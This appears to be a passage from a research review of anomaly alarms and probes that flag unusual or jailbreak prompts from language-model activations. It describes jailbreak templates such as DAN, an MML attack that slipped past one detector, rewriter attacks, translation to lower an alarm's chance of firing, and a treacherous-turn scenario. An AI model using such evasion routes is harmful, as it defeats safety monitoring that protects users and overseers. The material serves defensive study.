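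The energy score seems to pick up something different from the other measures. With typos in 20% of words, its correlation with Mahalanobis distance was −0.07 and with entropy 0.09. With typos in 80% of words, the correlations rose to 0.66 and 0.43, perhaps because severe corruption raises all three measures. Combining weakly related measures can improve detection. If the energy score and Mahalanobis distance were normally distributed and independent within each group of samples, using both would raise the AUROC at 20% typos from 0.815 to about 0.87.

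Suresh and colleagues also tested whether the energy score can identify text that is useful for training. They sorted misspelled stories into ten equal groups by score and fine-tuned the toy model on each group separately. When 80% of words had typos, the best group gave a final loss 3.2% lower than the lowest-scoring group. Sorting by Mahalanobis distance or entropy instead gave best gains of 1.9% and 0.3%, respectively.

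All the stories had about the same share of misspelled words, so the number of typos is unlikely to explain the gain. But high-scoring stories may have richer text, which could make them more useful with or without typos. The gains were very small for Llama.

### Choosing a threshold

AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, but an alarm needs a cut-off. Suresh and colleagues calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the energy score on the training text, and flag any sample that is too many standard deviations above the mean. For the toy model, with typos in 80% of words, they report:

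| Threshold | Clean samples accepted | Misspelled samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 0.5σ | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| μ + 1.0σ | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| μ + 1.5σ | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| μ + 2.0σ | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| μ + 2.5σ | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| μ + 3.0σ | 99.8% | 88.6% |

If clean and misspelled samples are equally common, a threshold of μ + 2σ gives the best overall accuracy, 98.8%. The clean samples' scores closely follow a normal distribution, since 97.7% of a normal distribution also lies below μ + 2σ. A user could therefore choose the false alarm rate in advance, at least for text like the training text.

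The share of anomalies the detector will catch is much harder to predict. With typos in only 20% of words, the AUROC is 0.815. If the misspelled samples' scores are normally distributed and as spread out as the clean ones, a threshold of μ + 2σ would flag only about 23% of the misspelled samples. It would flag even fewer if their scores are less spread out, as they seem to be at 80% typos. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the best threshold depends on the type and strength of the change. Finding it requires examples of the anomaly, which aren't available when the detector is meant for unknown inputs.

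They also propose the one-class support vector machine from their jailbreak experiment, but they report no results for it with the energy score.

The choice of layer seems to matter little for severe typos. Suresh and colleagues classified the same samples with each of the toy model's eight layers and measured agreement between the results with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. However, detectors that are nearly always right will agree on most samples even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two detectors that were each correct 97% of the time, and made mistakes independently, would have a kappa of about 0.88. A test with typos in 20% of words would better show whether the layers differ.

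### Which dictionaries can it use?

The method of Suresh and colleagues assumes that the sparse autoencoder was trained with an L1 penalty and has high explained variance and suitable sparsity. The L1 requirement rules out several large public suites, including Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope.

The formula doesn't require such a strict rule. It never counts features directly, and a TopK dictionary can still activate rarer or stronger features on unfamiliar text. Suppose k is 50 and every active feature has a strength of 2. Replacing 20 features that are active on 10% of training examples with 20 that are active on 0.1% raises the score by about 188 and leaves L0 unchanged. The score might work for both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, but Suresh and colleagues tested neither.

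To calculate s and every pᵢ for a public dictionary, a user needs activations from the dictionary's training text. Outsiders using Qwen-Scope would have to substitute another corpus, and the score would then measure distance from that corpus instead.

### Detecting unfamiliar images from features alone

SAID, the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses an SAE without using its reconstruction error. It works with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes:

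1. Train a TopK SAE on each of several layers of a finished classifier.
2. For each class and layer, calculate the average feature strengths over the training images, μ.
3. Run a new image through the classifier and note the class that it predicts.
4. At each layer, calculate the cosine similarity between the image's feature strengths, z, and the average for the predicted class.
5. Average the similarities over the layers and flag the image if the result is too low.

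SAID treats an image that the classifier labels "dog" as suspicious if its features don't look like those of other dogs. It needs the decoder only to train the SAE, so it would still flag an image that the SAE reconstructs well from the wrong features.

The classifiers were trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a vision transformer, SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 on eight datasets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods, which uses Mahalanobis distance. With ResNet-50, an older type of image model, SAID was only slightly ahead, at 0.896 against 0.893.

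Most of SAID's gain comes from images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs, where detection was already fairly easy. On the vision transformer, SAID scored 0.986 on handwritten digits, while the best competitor scored 0.947. On SSB-Hard and NINCO, two datasets with images more similar to ImageNet's, it tied with the best competitor or beat it by only 0.001.

A detector with a high average AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, SAID missed an average of 26% of unfamiliar ones on the vision transformer, compared with 34% for the best competitor. On ResNet-50, SAID missed slightly more than the best competitor, 30.5% against 29.3%.

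Using several layers improved detection on every dataset, because different changes show up at different depths. Unfamiliar textures and corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, and NINCO's images in the last. SAID also improved as the number of active features rose, until about 448 of the dictionary's 2,048 were active. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that more active features make reconstruction error a worse detector, so the best dictionary for comparing features may not be the best for measuring error.

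The experiments don't compare SAID with the reconstruction error of the same SAEs, so they can't show which signal is better. SAID would need changes to work on a language model, which has no short list of classes to compare a prompt with. A researcher could instead compare it with the average features of different kinds of prompt, such as coding questions or requests for stories, but a prompt that fits none of these groups might still be harmless.

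### Autoencoders trained on safe inputs

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a jailbreak detector based mainly on reconstruction error, for models that accept both images and text. The detector uses an ordinary autoencoder instead of an SAE, and it reconstructs a short list of safety estimates rather than the model's activation.

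At each layer, a linear classifier takes the activation of the last input token and estimates the probability that the request is unsafe. Liang and colleagues trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs, and kept the layers where they were at least 90% accurate. They then trained the autoencoder on 320 safe inputs to reconstruct each input's list of probabilities. They used no jailbreaks in training, and the detector flags a new input as an attack if its list has a high reconstruction error.

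They tested it on six kinds of attack:

| Model | Average AUROC | Attacks flagged at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0.982 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.984 | 76% |
| CogVLM | 0.970 | 72% |

As the last column shows, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss attacks when few false alarms are allowed. One attack, called MML, puts the harmful request in mirrored text and gives the model a scrambled list of the request's words. The AUROC for MML was between 0.88 and 0.96, but at a 1% false alarm rate the detector caught none of these attacks on any of the three models. A few safe inputs evidently scored higher than all of them. In one example, a harmless request for Python code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an MML attack.

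The results also depend on which safe inputs the test uses. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, reports an average AUROC of 0.9999 on all three models with safe inputs from the SEED-Bench dataset. With the same attacks but safe inputs from MM-Vet2, the average fell to between 0.968 and 0.982.

This detector seems to respond to signs of harm more than to unfamiliarity. Liang and colleagues gave it harmless questions unlike its training data, on art, computer science and mathematics. Average scores for these subjects were 0.03 to 0.13, about the same as for other safe inputs, while averages for attacks ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The linear classifiers had already removed most information unrelated to safety, so an unusual topic had little effect on the autoencoder's input.

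When Liang and colleagues removed the classifiers and trained the autoencoder on the raw activations of all layers, the average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, depending on the model. These values are all below chance, which means attacks tended to have lower reconstruction error than safe inputs. This is a reason not to assume that raw reconstruction error will reveal jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence about SAEs, which typically learn from millions or billions of activations at a single layer. Liang and colleagues' autoencoder had only 320 training examples, and for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, it would have had to learn to reconstruct about 131,000 numbers.

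## Does an anomaly alarm find dangerous inputs or only unusual ones?

An alarm based on reconstruction error finds unusual inputs, and it finds dangerous ones only if they are also unusual. Many dangerous prompts use plain English, and many unusual prompts are harmless. The alarm could still be useful, but it is a better reason to look closely at a prompt than to refuse it.

### What an alarm offers

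An anomaly alarm is attractive mainly because it needs no examples of attacks. A developer can't train a classifier to recognise a kind of jailbreak that nobody has seen yet, but can measure reconstruction error on ordinary prompts and flag anything outside the usual range. The check can also run before the model starts to answer.

High error is most useful as a warning that the dictionary represents an input poorly. If a dictionary leaves 65% of the variance unexplained on a Japanese prompt, as Koriagin and colleagues' English dictionary did, its features cover too little of the activation to support an explanation of the model's answer, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

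Such a warning partly addresses a worry raised on an online forum in 2024. Tests on GPT-2 had shown that dictionaries trained on 128-token sequences got much worse on longer ones. One researcher concluded that this would be a problem for detecting a treacherous turn, in which a model that has behaved well turns against its developers. Safety work would then need the dictionaries on the inputs where they are weakest. Another researcher replied that unusual behaviour need not involve unusual activations. If that is right, the dictionary would keep working during a treacherous turn, but an alarm based on its error would not go off.

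### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are hostile. The best threshold that Suresh and colleagues found for heavy typos accepts 97.7% of normal inputs and flags 99.8% of unusual ones. With those rates:

- hostile prompts caught: 0.998 × 100 ≈ 100
- false alarms: 0.023 × 99,900 ≈ 2,300
- share of alarms that are real: 100 / 2,400 ≈ 4%

This assumes that hostile prompts stand out from normal ones as clearly as stories with typos in 80% of words stand out from clean stories, which nobody has shown. If they stand out only as much as stories with typos in 20% of words, the results are far worse. The estimates for light typos below assume normally distributed scores with equal spread:

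| Hostile prompts stand out like | Threshold | Caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy typos | μ + 2σ | 100 | 2,300 | 4% |
| Heavy typos | μ + 3σ | 89 | 200 | 31% |
| Light typos | μ + 2σ | 23 | 2,300 | 1% |
| Light typos | μ + 3σ | 4 | 200 | 2% |

When attacks are rare, a threshold above μ + 2σ can remove most false alarms while missing few additional attacks, but only if the attacks have much higher anomaly scores than normal inputs.

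Even if only 4% of flagged prompts are hostile, the alarm might be acceptable, depending on what it triggers. If it blocks the prompt, the service refuses 2,300 harmless requests to stop 100 hostile ones. If it sends the prompt to a slower and more accurate check, that check examines only 2.4% of the traffic, but it can't catch hostile prompts that the alarm missed.

This estimate of false alarms is probably too low, because the 97.7% comes from clean stories like those in the dictionary's training text. Real users also send poems, source code and lists of ingredients. Shakespeare had a higher average energy score than stories with typos in half of their words, so a threshold low enough to catch most of the stories with typos would probably flag a lot of Shakespeare too. If 5% of the harmless prompts were this unusual and the alarm flagged half of them, there would be about 4,700 false alarms,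 and only 2% of alarms would be real.

### People whose prompts look unusual

If reconstruction error is higher in some languages, a single threshold will flag people who write in those languages more often. In an invented example, harmless English prompts have an average error of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and an alarm with a threshold of 120 flags 2.3% of them. If harmless Swahili prompts average 115 with the same standard deviation, the alarm flags 31% of them, about 13 times the English rate.

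Who triggers more false alarms depends on the dictionary's training text. Koriagin and colleagues' dictionary did worst on Japanese and Russian, which both have plenty of text online. But the problem is hardest to fix for languages with little text, because researchers can't easily add more to the training data. People who write in a dialect, make many spelling mistakes or dictate their prompts to imperfect software could also trigger more false alarms.

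A separate threshold for each language would help. Raising the Swahili threshold to 135 brings its false alarm rate back to 2.3%. This works less well if the error on harmless prompts also varies more in that language. If the standard deviation in Swahili were 20, the threshold would have to be 155 to keep the same false alarm rate. An attack that added 30 to the error would then trigger the alarm 84% of the time in English but only 31% of the time in Swahili. Swahili speakers would have less protection, and an attacker could translate a prompt into Swahili to make the alarm less likely to trigger.

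Setting each threshold also requires harmless prompts like those people actually send. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents an alarm that learns its threshold from 200 harmless examples. Without an SAE, it measures how the activation at the last prompt token changes from each layer to the next and flags unusual patterns of change. A general set of instructions did not work as calibration data for emails or questions about code, so a threshold for "Swahili" might fail in the same way if it were set using news articles but users sent chat messages.

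The false alarm rate also exceeded its 10% target, reaching 12.5–15.7% in tests of hidden backdoors and 13–22% in tests of jailbreaks. Min and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. But chance alone should sometimes give a rate below the target, so there may be a systematic cause as well. A stricter target would make the shortage worse, because with a target of 2.3%, only about five of the 200 examples would lie above the threshold.

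When a user mixes English with Hindi, or writes Hindi in Latin letters, it's unclear which language's threshold should apply.

### Dangerous prompts in ordinary English

A request for help with stalking a former partner can be one short, correctly spelled sentence. Its form need not be unusual for the model or the dictionary, and a dictionary trained on web pages or chats may have features for everything in the request.

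Min and colleagues tested how much their alarm's success depended on the form of a prompt. The alarm flagged 92–100% of prompts that used "DAN", a role-play template in which the model pretends to have no restrictions. For plainly worded harmful requests without a template, it flagged 27% on Llama 3 8B, not far above its false alarm rate, and up to 92% on Qwen 2.5 14B.

They take the figure for Qwen as a sign that the larger model distinguishes harmful content even without a template. That is possible, but the harmful requests and the harmless calibration examples came from different datasets and may also differ in style. Harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones would be a fairer comparison.

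*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) provides stronger evidence that an anomaly score can detect harm. Its method finds the main direction along which the activations of 200 safe prompts vary. It then measures the angle between that direction and a new prompt's activation, and flags the prompt if that angle is rare among safe prompts. The AUROC was at least 0.937 for all six model variants, and 1.000 for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones with aggressive wording.

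These results may partly reflect the choice of prompts. The angles of the harmful prompts had a standard deviation of only 0.03 radians, compared with 0.27 for the safe ones. The models might represent harm very consistently, or the harmful prompts might have been very similar in form.

The study also found that harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one model but smaller angles in another, so its score flags both unusually large and unusually small angles. An alarm that flags only high reconstruction error would miss any attack whose error was unusually low.

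### Better coverage means fewer alarms

Improving a dictionary can make the alarm worse at detecting attacks. Suppose a jailbreak template produces high error because the dictionary has no feature for it. If researchers add enough examples of the template to the training text, the dictionary may learn one. The error then falls to a normal level, and the alarm stops flagging the template.

This matters most for what Assogba and colleagues call wrapper attacks, which put a harmful request inside a template. A popular template repeats the same words in thousands of prompts, so a dictionary can learn it fairly easily. The other type, rewriter attacks, rephrases the whole request, often with a language model. The result may read like ordinary text and never have high error. An alarm based on error is therefore likely to work best on new templates.

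Researchers who lose the alarm may gain a feature that identifies the attack, but they still have to find that feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for Gemma Scope features that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. On the type of question used for the search, the best single features were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations.

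On other types of question, both gave inconsistent results. The dictionary often had a good feature for the new type, but the search had not selected it. Combining more features raised accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single feature on new ones. Researchers who search with old jailbreaks could similarly overlook a feature in the dictionary that works well for a new one.

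Training a second dictionary on the first one's errors, as Koriagin and colleagues did, might preserve the alarm while adding the features. If the second dictionary were trained on jailbreaks, the first one's error would still flag them, and the second one's features could help identify them. Any error left after adding both outputs would indicate something neither dictionary had learned. Nobody seems to have tried this with attacks, and the shortage of jailbreak text would make it difficult.

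An alarm can also use the features instead of the reconstruction error, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* does for images. There, GPT-5.5 labelled each feature based on the 25 training images that activated it most strongly. The labels of the active features tended to fit familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. A similar check on text might catch the Finnish contract that a dictionary reconstructs with zero error using a chemistry feature.

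### Comparisons with supervised probes

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to determine whether a model produced an output in its usual way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center, 2022) gives the example of an AI system that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. When the system predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, the aim is to tell whether that prediction is based on the diamond staying in place or on someone tampering with the cameras.

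The research group EleutherAI tested the idea on "quirky" models. It trained them to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule when the name came from another group, such as Bob. It then trained the detectors only on easy Alice questions and tested whether they could pick out the Bob questions from a harder set.

In EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the best method for judging one prompt at a time used Mahalanobis distance and had an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B. A method that could also compare each prompt with a batch of unlabelled test prompts reached 0.94. EleutherAI also developed methods that estimate how parts of the model affect its answer, but its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that these did not consistently beat methods that use only activations.

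SAEs did not help either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested two scores based on SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. The first counts the active features that were never active on the training questions, and its average AUROC was 0.737. The second is a simplified Mahalanobis distance between feature strengths, and it averaged 0.729. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the activations averaged 0.741. The feature count and the ordinary distance also did well and badly on the same tasks, and their results had a correlation of 0.99. Neither SAE score used reconstruction error, so this is only indirect evidence about an alarm that does.

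The feature count worked slightly better when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.747) than when their answers would differ (0.715). It seems to have detected that the model was answering as Bob, not that the answer was wrong.

All the methods did poorly on Llama for tasks other than arithmetic. On questions about city populations, the average AUROC was 0.494, although Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gives the work a lower priority.

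Supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples, can do much better if the labels match the target. Min and colleagues compared their alarm with LLMScan, a supervised detector trained separately for each model and attack. LLMScan had an AUROC of 0.99–1.00 in three of four settings. On average, its AUROC was 0.16 higher than the alarm's on Llama 3 8B but only 0.03 higher on Qwen 2.5 14B, and it used 65 to 113 times as many computing resources.

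Probes can also take little compute. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) trained small classifiers on activations from Llama 3.1 8B to recognise harmful prompts. Their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 99% on WildJailbreak but 83% and 84% on two other datasets. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a jailbreak defence for production use, trains linear probes to find harmful content in the model's output. This can catch a dangerous answer even if the prompt looked ordinary, though expert testers still found jailbreaks that worked across many requests.

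A supervised probe can perform worse than an anomaly score if its training labels don't match the target. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect Bob's answers in Mistral. Its AUROC was 0.642, compared with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance.

Probes for harmful prompts have similar trouble with new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that these probes were nearly perfect on data like their training examples but failed to generalise to other datasets. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

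Supervised detectors that work on the text itself can also flag harmless but unfamiliar text as an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will process. A simple detector based on word frequencies wrongly flagged 25% of harmless legal prompts. Another, based on a small language model, caught only 44% of attacks in prompts about code.

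Nobody seems to have compared an SAE's reconstruction error with a supervised probe on the same prompts. The most informative test would leave one kind of attack out of the probe's training data. Reconstruction error needs no labelled attacks, so it has the best chance of catching attacks the probe misses when the probe wasn't trained on that kind.
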